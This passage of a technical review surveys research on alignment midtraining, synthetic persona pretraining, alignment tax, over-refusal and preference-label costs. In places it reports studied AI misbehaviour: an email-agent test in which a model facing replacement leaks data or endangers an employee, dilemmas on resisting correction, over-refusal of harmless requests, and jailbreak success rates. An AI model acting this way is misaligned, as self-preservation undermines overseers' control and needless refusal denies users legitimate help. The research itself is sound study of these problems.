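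Other design differences probably contributed. OpenAI used about a sixteenth as much synthetic text as Tice and colleagues' main models, although its 340 million tokens are close to the 500 million in their late versions. It trained on these documents alone instead of mixing them into other text. Its model was also already more aligned, which left less room for improvement. The model reasoned before each answer, which may have made it depend less on its initial prediction of what an AI would do.

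Post-training also differed. Tice and colleagues used SFT and DPO with some safety examples, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning with none. According to OpenAI, the harm from misaligned documents tended to disappear during reasoning training. Post-training can't explain everything, because a gap between the models remained on the familiar questions after the same training. Separating these causes would require running the chat tests on Tice and colleagues' models or applying their post-training to OpenAI's model.

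### Animal welfare and later fine-tuning

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, examined how later training affects compassion for animals, a value that ordinary alignment data rarely mention. They generated a few thousand documents, mostly in the style of institutional reports, claiming that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals. Using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they compared training on these documents with training on questions about animals paired with compassionate answers. Their test, ANIMA, has 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management, and a language model grades the answers.

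The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the model trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000 examples, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant. The unrelated examples seem to have improved general question-answering, which would explain why the score of the model trained on questions and answers rose.

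The first comparison favoured the documents, because the training loss covered about 5.1 million tokens of them and only 0.2 million tokens of the answers. The later disappearance of their advantage is more informative, because a thorough change in the model's values should not have faded so fast during training on a few thousand examples about other subjects.

The effects that Tice and colleagues found lasted much longer. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this may be because Tice and colleagues started from base models, while they themselves trained on documents after instruction tuning. But when Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran another experiment starting from the base version of Llama, SFT greatly reduced compassion there too. The difference in scale seems at least as likely an explanation, since even Tice and colleagues' late versions used about 100 times as many synthetic tokens. Brazilek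 and Tidmarsh also trained only small adapters added to the model, not all of its parameters.

The kind of later training seems to matter. In the same experiment with the base model, reinforcement learning from a general reward model did not reduce compassion. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) studied an 8B model midtrained to have compassion for animals and found that helpfulness training weakened this value, while fine-tuning on code preserved or strengthened it. The proposed reason is that helpfulness training changes the internal representations that carry the value. If that is right, training on OpenAI's mathematics and coding problems should have weakened what the documents had taught only slightly, which is another reason to think that OpenAI's documents did not generalise far in the first place.

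Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents linking compassion to AI assistants raised scores more than documents praising compassion without mentioning AI. This supports the idea that the model has to connect the described behaviour with the character it will later play. They found no significant change in jailbreak resistance, measured power-seeking or HellaSwag scores.

### Giving the assistant a voice in pretraining

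In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) try to build that connection directly by adding comments in the future assistant's voice to ordinary web text, rather than adding descriptions of a good AI. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty and autonomy, which a language model used to write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents. A classifier had scored half of this text as harmful, and the other half was a random sample of harmless text. They inserted each reflection somewhere inside its document, after a special token that later introduces the assistant's replies in conversations.

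The harmful text stays in the training data, and the model learns to predict both the text and the objection to it. This combines the marker in Korbak and colleagues' conditional training with the explanations in mistake analysis. The classifier was rather crude. Claude Opus 4.6 rescored 975 documents that the classifier had given the worst harmfulness score and judged 61% of them harmless.

Minder and colleagues trained five 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. The data included reflections from the start for one model, the same reflections only at the end for another, and them at both points for a third. The two comparison models had none. All five then received the same SFT on 300,000 conversations. The model that had written the reflections also wrote the answers in these conversations, under the same constitution. None of the training used human preference pairs.

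On four-choice questions about following the constitution, the model trained with reflections from the start scored 66.7%, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. It also chose the risky option about 18 points less often in moral dilemmas that the training data did not target. The model that saw reflections only at the end showed no such improvement in the dilemmas. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks. General benchmark scores were similar, though slightly lower for the models that saw reflections at the end.

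The one exception was dilemmas about whether an AI should resist changes that people want to make to it, where the ordinary model made the fewest misaligned choices. This matters for alignment because a model that has learned to value honesty and justice may still resist correction.

Most of the effect in Minder and colleagues' experiment appeared only after post-training, whereas Tice and colleagues found that aligned documents had a large effect before it. Before SFT, the model with early reflections led the ordinary one by 52.1% to 49.3% on the constitution questions, which could easily be chance, and by 2.8 points in the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues think that pretraining creates a character and that SFT has to attach the assistant to it, which they call persona binding. When they used the conversations' original answers for SFT, the advantage from early reflections in the dilemmas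 disappeared.

They also removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. On average, the model with early reflections still cited the missing article about 21% as often as after full SFT. The ordinary model never cited it, since it had not seen the article anywhere. So some content from pretraining reaches the assistant, though citing an article is easier than acting on it.

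Experiments with a smaller model suggest that the method works best when the model learns both the harmful text and the reflections on it, and also sees reflections on harmless text. When Minder and colleagues trained the model on the reflections but not on the harmful documents around them, its score on the constitution questions fell to nearly that of the ordinary model. Using reflections on only harmful or only harmless documents also weakened the results.

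These findings are preliminary. Minder and colleagues measured values from the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, because such small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely. They trained each model only once. At the smaller scale, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, scores on the dilemmas improved by only about 2 points. They interpret this smaller improvement as a sign that the benefit grows with scale, but two scales are too few to establish a trend.

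Some conclusions have also changed since Minder, Jiao and colleagues posted early results from the smaller model. They had found that early reflections protected against jailbreaks better than late ones, and that the protection vanished when SFT used a different token for the assistant. In the full paper, late reflections protect at least as well as early ones, and matching the token makes little difference.

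The effect on values survived some further training. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, all models followed the constitution less well, but those with early reflections still followed it better than the others. Resistance to jailbreaks was more fragile. The share of direct harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. Minder and colleagues have not yet tested whether the values survive reinforcement learning.

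## What happens to task accuracy

Alignment training can make a model worse at mathematics or coding even when the training data contain nothing about those subjects. Researchers measure this alignment tax by subtracting the trained model's benchmark score from that of an earlier version, but the choice of earlier version varies. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the pretrained model, while *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the reference model from preference training. The reference model is the better choice for judging a contrastive method because the comparison then excludes any accuracy already lost during supervised fine-tuning.

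Askell and colleagues found in 2021 that the loss of accuracy from alignment depended on model size. Prompting for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour lowered small models' scores, but large models lost little or nothing. In 2022, however, RLHF lowered the accuracy of InstructGPT, a large model. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses by mixing pretraining text into the training. This worked better than increasing the KL penalty, which lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading-comprehension scores. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the weights from before and after alignment, though a small loss remained.

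### Four causes and how to detect them

A model may get a chemistry question wrong after safety training because the training moved its whole style of answering away from its starting distribution. A developer can't tell this from the score alone, but can check for it by estimating the KL divergence from the starting model or by comparing the two models' answers to questions unrelated to safety.

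The model may also have forgotten chemistry because the new data gave it no practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests measuring how well the model predicts held-out pretraining text. If its predictions suddenly get worse, that points to forgetting. If they stay stable and a few worked examples in the prompt restore the skill, the training has probably suppressed it without erasing it. These are rules of thumb, and worked examples can also teach a model something new, so a restored skill doesn't prove that the model had retained it.

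Third, the model may have refused to answer because the question mentioned a poison. Counting refusals on harmless requests would reveal this. Finally, training on rejected solutions may have made valid reasoning steps less likely. A developer can detect that by tracking the log-probability of correct solutions during training and accuracy at each checkpoint.

### Large losses in reasoning models

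Some of the largest reported losses come from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. They used two datasets, DirectRefusal, in which every answer has the same short thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, in which the model reasons at length before answering.

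| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight GPUs and lowered accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. Across these two datasets, the safer model was also less accurate, but losing accuracy doesn't always make a model safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4% while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

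A third model, DeepSeek32B, lost only one point on GPQA after training on SafeChain. A larger DeepSeek model had written that dataset, so Huang and colleagues suggested that data resembling a model's own output does less damage. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by having the smaller s1.1-7B rewrite the safety data in its own words before training on them. The model's average on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal data, but only to 48.7% with the rewritten version. Safe answers rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original data and to 96.3% with the rewritten data. Rewriting two other datasets also improved average reasoning accuracy, by 21.2 points for R1-ACT and 3.4 for STAR-1.

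Xie and colleagues measured drift by comparing the trained models' answers to mathematics problems with those of the starting model. As they added more of the original safety data, the answers became less similar and accuracy fell. As they replaced more of the data with rewritten examples, both similarity and accuracy recovered. This fits the drift explanation, but rewriting also removes the fixed short thought from DirectRefusal. The original data may have taught the model to stop thinking early, which would reduce accuracy on mathematics in particular. Having a different model rewrite the data at the same length would help separate the two explanations.

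Both studies used SFT on safe answers alone, so rejected responses caused none of this damage. A contrastive method therefore shouldn't be assumed to cause the whole difference in accuracy between an aligned model and its starting point.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead mix reasoning problems into reinforcement learning for safety. When the safety update would harm reasoning, they remove the part that conflicts:

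new safety gradient = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] · g_r

Here g_s and g_r are the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses. If g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−0.6, 0.8), they conflict in the first coordinate, and the method changes g_s to (0, 0.8). The safety update then has no effect on the reasoning loss, at least for very small steps and the reasoning problems in that batch.

With this method, a 7B model's average score on five task benchmarks fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%, but its score on one of them, the programming test LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Those two LiveCodeBench percentages match a test of 166 problems, so the model solved ten fewer.

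### Why negative terms are risky for mathematics

Training that lowers the probability of rejected responses adds a risk, especially in mathematics. Mao, Xu and colleagues point out in *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (2025) that a correct and an incorrect solution often share most of their tokens. In their example, one solution begins "First 3 + 5 = 8" and the other "First 3 + 5 = 7". The model gives the 8 a probability of 0.8 and the 7 a probability of 0.05.

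The shared beginning cancels out of the DPO loss, so the two responses differ by only one token. Suppose the reference model gave 8 and 7 equal probability. The model now gives 8, the right answer, 16 times the probability of 7, a log-probability gap of 2.77. With β at 0.1, the sigmoid factor that controls the size of DPO's steps has only fallen from 0.50 to 0.43, so DPO keeps pushing the 7 down almost as hard as before. A larger β would make it stop sooner. But ordinary pairs differ in many tokens and build up a large gap quickly, so that larger β would end their training too early.

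DPO also penalizes correct steps that follow the mistake. If the wrong solution continues with "7 × 2 = 14", DPO makes that correct arithmetic less likely along with the rest of the rejected response. The correct solution probably contains a very similar step, "8 × 2 = 16". Razin and colleagues' work suggests that when a model represents two responses this similarly, training can lower the probability of both.

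Mao and colleagues observed such a collapse. They first trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on mathematics, then had each model write 16 solutions to each of 12,800 problems and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. During DPO, accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly and then dropped sharply. Adding an SFT term for the correct solutions prevented the collapse, but the developer then has to choose its weight.

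### Bidirectional negative feedback

Mao and colleagues' own remedy is the bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss, which weakens the push on a token as its probability moves away from the reference model's, in either direction. If p is the token's current probability and p_ref its probability under the reference model, the push on the token's score has the strength

p · (1 − p_ref)/p_ref, when p is below p_ref

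1 − p, when p is at or above p_ref

and the loss divides this by the length of the response. Suppose a token in a rejected response starts at 0.2. The push is 0.8 at first, 0.4 when the probability has fallen to 0.1, and 0.08 when it has fallen to 0.02. If the loss simply minimised the log-probability, the push would grow from 0.8 to 0.98 over the same range.

To get this effect, BNF changes the target in the SFT loss. Ordinary SFT gives the actual next token a target probability of 1. BNF uses p/p_ref when that is below 1, and divides the rest among the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. For rejected responses it reverses the sign of the loss. BNF has no β to tune and doesn't need paired responses. It limits how far a rejected token's probability falls, but the probability it loses still goes mostly to tokens that were already likely, as in the squeezing effect.

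In the main experiments, a reward model formed preference pairs by choosing the best and worst of five answers to each general instruction. The table shows selected results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A language model judged the answers to the two question-answering benchmarks, Wild-Bench and Arena-Hard. The other four benchmarks test reasoning: GSM8K, the hardest problems in MATH, CRUX (predicting what code does) and a corrected version of MMLU. SimPO and IPO are variants of DPO.

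| Training | Wild-Bench score | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | CRUX (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 36.1 | 78.5 | 6.8 | 38.1 | 62.4 |
| DPO | 39.5 | 62.2 | 70.5 | 8.5 | 31.8 | 56.4 |
| SimPO | 37.2 | 52.5 | 56.6 | 6.0 | 32.6 | 55.0 |
| IPO | 36.1 | 51.3 | 79.9 | 9.2 | 39.2 | 59.8 |
| KTO | 34.7 | 45.8 | 78.8 | 10.0 | 38.9 | 63.7 |
| BNF | 37.5 | 52.1 | 77.0 | 9.3 | 35.4 | 61.4 |

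BNF matched SimPO on question answering and scored 20 points higher on GSM8K. Mao and colleagues say it has the lowest alignment tax, based on its average rank across all six benchmarks. On the four reasoning tests alone, however, the average score fell by 0.7 points with BNF and rose with both IPO and KTO. IPO also came within a point or two of BNF on question answering. BNF is a good compromise on this model, but IPO and KTO preserve reasoning better.

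The results also depended on the model. With Mistral-7B, BNF scored lower than DPO on GSM8K (39.7% against 42.2%), but the two methods had nearly equal reasoning averages. With Gemma-2-9B, DPO raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 54.5% to 81.3% without lowering the reasoning average. Training on rejected responses therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy, and delta learning even raised average benchmark scores.

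### Trading toxicity against accuracy

A single pair of alignment and accuracy scores can make a method look better than it is, because almost any method can be tuned to keep more accuracy with less alignment. When Mao and colleagues lowered BNF's learning rate by a third, Llama-3's GSM8K score rose from 77.0% to 78.4% and its Arena-Hard win rate fell from 52.1% to 49.3%. If one method reaches 2% toxicity at 60% accuracy and another reaches 4% at 62%, neither is clearly better. A developer needs to train models with each method at several settings, plot toxicity against accuracy, and compare the curves.

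Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, describe a detoxification method that suits this kind of test because one number sets the balance. Its loss is

ordinary fine-tuning loss + λ · KL(model ‖ nearest acceptable distribution)

The nearest acceptable distribution is the one that changes the model least while making enough of its output pass a toxicity check. Suppose a model gives two polite replies probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and an insult 0.2. If every reply has to pass, this distribution gives the polite replies 0.625 and 0.375 and the insult zero. The polite replies keep their relative odds, so in principle only the toxicity changes. In practice, a smaller auxiliary model has to estimate, token by token, how likely the finished reply is to pass.

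A larger λ pushes the model more strongly towards acceptable replies. Running the method at several values of λ shows how toxicity varies with measures such as commonsense accuracy. Meng and colleagues report a better balance between low toxicity and general performance than similar methods. Their model also learned from toxic text to recognise toxicity about as well as an ordinarily fine-tuned model, while producing less of it.

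### Over-refusal

A model that answers every message with "I can't help with that" gets a perfect score on any test that counts harmful answers, but it also refuses harmless requests, such as a nervous speaker asking for advice about a presentation. Knowledge benchmarks can miss this problem completely because their questions rarely resemble harmful requests, and many evaluations only compare the probabilities that the model gives to options A to D, so it cannot refuse.

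Sun and colleagues measured refusals on three sets of harmless requests, many of which look harmful. The table compares the averages with the share of safe answers to harmful requests.

| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests (%) | Refusals of harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before safety training | 51.7 | 4.7 |
| SafeChain | 59.3 | 2.0 |
| STAR-1 | 94.3 | 35.0 |
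| RealSafe-R1 | 97.1 | 64.7 |
| SAVeR² without harmless requests in training | 99.0 | 47.7 |
| SAVeR² with harmless requests in training | 96.1 | 22.3 |

One version of SAVeR² lost only 0.7 points on its benchmark average, and its MMLU score rose from 48.6% to 50.4%. This appears to be the same version that refused 47.7% of harmless requests, since the reported safety scores match. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have concluded that the safety training had little downside.

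Adding harmless requests to the training data more than halved the false refusals but lowered the safety score by three points. To rank the methods, Sun and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the safety score and the share of harmless requests answered. This is a sensible choice because a model that refuses everything scores 100 on safety and 0 on harmless requests, which gives a harmonic mean of 0 but an ordinary average of 50.

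Training on very little data can cause over-refusal. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on ten examples from STAR-1, and its share of safe answers rose from 38.3% to 98.2%. But the share of requests it answered on XSTest fell from 100% to 30.2%. XSTest is a set of harmless requests with alarming wording. The type of data matters too. The model answered 81.2% of XSTest requests after training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which teaches it to judge whether a request is harmful, and 43.8% after training on ten harmful examples from that dataset.

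Researchers also disagree about what counts as harmless. One of Huang and colleagues' examples of a "harmful" question asks for a Spanish swear word. Many users would consider it a mistake to refuse, so a lower harm score may partly reflect over-refusal.

### Telling a loss from noise

Many of the differences in this literature are too small for the tests that measured them. On 1,000 questions, a model with 70% accuracy has a standard error of

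√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145

or about 1.4 percentage points. If its score drops to 69% after alignment training, the drop is smaller than the standard error of either score, so nobody can tell it from no loss at all.

Comparing the two models question by question gives a more precise estimate of the change in accuracy. Suppose that on a 1,000-question test, the trained model gets 55 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 45 right that it used to get wrong. Accuracy falls by one point, with a standard error of about one point, so the result is still inconclusive. If only ten answers had changed, all from right to wrong, the same one-point loss would be hard to attribute to chance. Papers should therefore report how many answers changed in each direction. If answers changed at the same rates as in the first example, a test would need about 4,000 questions for a one-point loss to reach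 two standard errors.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, reduced VibeThinker-3B's unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9% with safety training. The model's accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. The standard error of each score is about 1.8 points, so the test could easily have missed a real loss of two or three points. They trained the model once and acknowledge that they still need a separate test of over-refusal.

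### What a fair test needs

For a fair comparison, a method and its baseline need the same amount of training as well as the same starting model. When Mao and colleagues removed one response from every pair, GSM8K accuracy after BNF was 80.1% instead of 77.0%. They credit the absence of pairs, but the model also trained on half as many responses. Latif and colleagues' method used 30 training prompts, while the reinforcement learning method they compared it with used 1,000, so, as they point out, the comparison can't show which algorithm is better.

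Each method also needs several training runs with different random seeds. Using more test questions reduces the error from the choice of questions, but it doesn't measure how much the result would change if the model were trained again. Xie and colleagues' two drift experiments both seem to include a model trained on 600 original DirectRefusal examples, yet its accuracy is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. If the settings were the same, the variation between runs is larger than most of the effects researchers want to measure. Variation between runs also makes the average loss in *Alignment Pretraining* uncertain.

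The developer should also decide before training how much accuracy loss is acceptable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 2% to 5% on MMLU as a typical limit. The whole confidence interval for the loss then has to stay below the chosen limit. Without a limit, a finding of "no significant difference" can be mistaken for evidence of no loss, especially in a small test, which is more likely to miss a real one.

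Suppose the largest acceptable loss in accuracy is two points, and five pairs of runs show losses of 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 points compared with the baseline. The average loss is 1.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.8. The method lowers accuracy on these questions, but by an acceptable amount. A single pair of runs could have shown almost no loss or a loss close to the limit. Refusals of harmless requests should have a separate limit in the same test, because the average accuracy loss can stay within its limit even if the model refuses many of these requests.

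## How much human preference data is saved

A claim that a method needs less human data can refer to any of four savings. Suppose a developer wants a model to prefer the practice-run reply to the sick-call reply. The developer may need people to compare fewer pairs of replies, or may need fewer demonstrations, which are examples of good replies for the model to imitate. A language model may do the comparing for much less money, even if the number of labels stays the same. Or the developer may need no new labels, because someone else has already paid to train an assistant that prefers the practice run. Front-loading is supposed to reduce the number of human comparisons, but many studies measure one of the other savings.

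### Preference model pretraining

The closest early test of front-loading is preference model pretraining. Askell and colleagues trained a preference model on about 8.3 million ready-made pairs from public data before giving it 500 or 5,000 task-specific pairs. Of the public pairs, 5.8 million were pairs of Stack Exchange answers, ranked by upvotes and by whether the questioner had accepted them, and 1.1 million were pairs of Reddit comments, also ranked by votes. The other 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, so the worse text was often deliberately bad.

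A cruder, binary form of these pairs transferred best. A ranked pair teaches the model that answer A is better than answer B. To make the binary form, Askell and colleagues put the word "GOOD" or "BAD" in front of each answer and created two new pairs. One ranks A marked "GOOD" above A marked "BAD", and the other ranks B marked "BAD" above B marked "GOOD". After 500 task-specific pairs, models that had started with the binary form were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those that had started with rankings. After 5,000 pairs, the difference was about 2 points.

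Their explanation is that a detailed ranking learned from votes may contradict the ranking the later task needs, so the model has to unlearn it. They tested this with 676 meaningless symbols in an arbitrary order. The more they scrambled the order during pretraining, the more slowly the model learned the true order afterwards, and with enough scrambling it did worse than with no pretraining. Dividing the symbols into a good half and a bad half worked about as well as a moderately scrambled ranking. This is encouraging for training on deliberately bad replies, which also divides examples crudely into good and bad.

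Askell and colleagues also tried replacing the worse Reddit comment in each pair with text from a language model. This improved transfer to HellaSwag and, slightly, to summaries, but had mixed effects on ethics questions. The HellaSwag and summary tests contain model-written text, which may explain the difference. In all these experiments, the model was also trained to imitate the better text in each pair. When trained on the comparisons alone, it eventually did worse than a model that had skipped this training stage.

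With 500 task-specific pairs, the method helped only models with more than about a billion parameters. Of the seven tests, only the one on summaries used human comparisons of answers, so the evidence that the method saves human preference data comes mainly from one dataset. The method reduces the need for new judgments, but it still uses millions of votes that Stack Exchange and Reddit users had already cast.

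Later attempts to train on public votes went less well. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained three base models with SFT and then DPO on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains Reddit comments ranked by score. All three models became less helpful. Votes also depend on humour and visibility, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tried the same dataset and found no meaningful improvement after correcting for length. Neither study followed the Reddit pairs with better task-specific ones, as Askell and colleagues did, so votes may still be useful for a reward model's initial training. But recent recipes, such as those for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, get their cheap comparisons from language models instead.

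### Model spec midtraining saves demonstrations

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of demonstrations a model needs. Before alignment fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents that discuss the model spec and the reasons behind it. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave.

One group of researchers argues that demonstrations alone often leave the intended principle unclear. In a small experiment, they trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec. Both specs favoured cheeses such as cream cheese over Brie, one because they were affordable and the other because they were American. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese preferences. The copy trained on the affordability spec came to prefer affordable options in areas such as art and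 transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

In the main test, the model acts as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. Training on the documents and then on demonstrations reduced the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on demonstrations with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

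Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data for comparable results. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times less when the demonstrations contained no reasoning and 10 times less when they did. At a ratio of 40, 2,000 demonstrations would give results comparable to those from 80,000. These ratios exclude the documents from the training data and come from one training run per setting.

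This experiment can't show a saving in human comparisons, because the fine-tuning used demonstrations and no preference pairs. The documents' advantage also disappeared in one case: Qwen3-32B did about as well without them when it was fine-tuned on a large number of demonstrations that included reasoning. Both versions were then close to zero misalignment, so a harder test might still have shown a difference.

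Li and colleagues' results look more encouraging than those of OpenAI's midtraining test, in which similar documents had little effect outside the situations they described. But Li and colleagues' spec dealt directly with self-preservation, which is also what they tested. They then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of the principles in the documents, whereas OpenAI left out safety training. The documents may therefore work mainly by helping a model interpret later demonstrations.

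People still have to decide what the spec should contain, and its wording affects the result. When the spec had only short rules, Qwen2.5-32B sometimes reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced this reasoning from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%.

### What a label costs

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that it cost $0.67 to have a person compare two summaries and $0.06 to have a language model do it. They calculated the human cost from Google Cloud's labelling price of about $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words per comparison. They calculated the model cost from GPT-4's price for reading each pair twice, with the summaries swapped the second time. Google's PaLM 2 supplied the labels in the experiments, so neither figure is what the researchers paid. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training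 annotators.

Banerjee and colleagues' more recent estimates are further apart, at $1.30 for a human-labeled pair and about $0.01 for a synthetic pair about helpfulness or $0.02 for one about summaries. The synthetic prices include writing the conversation and both answers. The human price comes from an earlier red-teaming project, in which crowdworkers tried to make models misbehave, so it is only a rough guide to the price of comparisons.

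Most of the cost of the synthetic data comes from judging it. For about 105,000 helpfulness pairs, writing the conversations cost about $16 and judging them cost $1,053, because the judge voted 32 times on each pair at about $0.0003 per vote. RLCD needs no judge because it labels each answer according to the prompt that produced it, but this saves only about a cent per pair. At these prices, skipping the judge is worthwhile only if the prompts give better labels than the judge does.

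Banerjee and colleagues then compared human and synthetic pairs at equal cost. For helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Most of the benefit of training on synthetic pairs came within the first few hundred dollars. Human pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset became competitive only at $13,000, where they beat the best synthetic result for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B but not for Olmo-3-7B. For summaries, human pairs still did worse than synthetic ones at $13,000.

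A small amount of human data was sometimes worse than none. Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, 20% after training on 230 human preference pairs, and 42% after training on 6,000. Spending more on synthetic data did not always help either. Olmo-3-7B's win rate for helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget for synthetic data reached $1,000.

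This comparison doesn't isolate the value of a human label. The synthetic answers came from a model that had already gone through SFT, and the base models learned to imitate the chosen answers before DPO, so they may have benefited more from those answers than from the judge's labels. A language model also gave the final scores, and it could favour answers that another language model had selected.

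### How well model labels work

Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using the same pairs with either human or AI labels. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. In the table, agreement is the AI labeler's best result from several prompts. The last two rows show how often human raters preferred the trained model to the SFT model or, for harmlessness, the percentage of answers that were harmless.

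| Measure (%) | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels agreeing with human labels | 78.0 | 69.1 | 72.1 |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on human labels | 79.3 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on AI labels | 74.2 | 67.8 | 69.7 |
| Result of RLHF | 73 | 64 | 76 |
| Result of RLAIF | 71 | 63 | 88 |

The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human preferences, but the resulting assistants were about as good on two tasks and better on harmlessness. One possible reason is that the human labels used to measure accuracy are noisy, so a reward model is marked wrong when its answer differs from a careless label, even if its answer is better.

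A judge's agreement with people is therefore an unreliable guide to how well its labels will work in training. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on 62.7% of summaries, yet raters preferred the assistant trained on its labels to the SFT model 68% of the time, close to the 71% for the largest model. In another experiment, a better prompt raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%, and raters preferred the resulting assistant in 59% of direct comparisons. Each result comes from a single pair of assistants, so neither is enough to establish how much label quality matters.

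Lee and colleagues point out that people agreed with one another on 73–77% of summaries in the same dataset, slightly less than the 78% on which the model agreed with people. But they measured the model only on pairs where the human labeler was highly confident, which are probably easier. Banerjee and colleagues checked a newer judge against two of their own team. The two people agreed with each other on 80% of helpfulness comparisons, and the judge agreed with one on 72% and the other on 76%. For summaries, the two people agreed on only 60%, while the judge agreed with one on 78% and the other on 66%. Each task had 50 comparisons, so each percentage has a standard error of about 6 points. Taking both studies together, a good judge seems to agree with people about as often as they agree with each other.

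### Asking people about the hard pairs

A developer can also pay people to label only the pairs that a model probably mislabeled. In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4o label every pair, then trained a reward model on those labels. Suppose GPT-4o mistakenly preferred the sick-call reply. If honest advice won in most similar pairs, the reward model will probably score the practice run higher, contradicting GPT-4o's label.

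RLTHF ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports their labels. It reverses the lowest-ranked labels without human review and sends the next-lowest pairs to people. The next reward model trains on the human labels, repeated four times to give them more weight, and on the AI labels that the current one supports strongly enough. Xu and colleagues ran this process on a quarter of each dataset, with people labelling 4% of that quarter in each round. The final reward model then relabeled the whole dataset.

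With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's labels. With human labels for 7% of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 78.8%. At $1.30 per label, labelling 6% of HH-RLHF instead of all 161,000 training pairs would cut the cost of human labels from about $209,000 to $12,600.

Xu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on different sets of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the DPO-trained model's answers to those of the SFT model.

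| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF (%) | TL;DR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o's labels, with human labels for randomly chosen pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human labels, as published | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7 | 60.2 |

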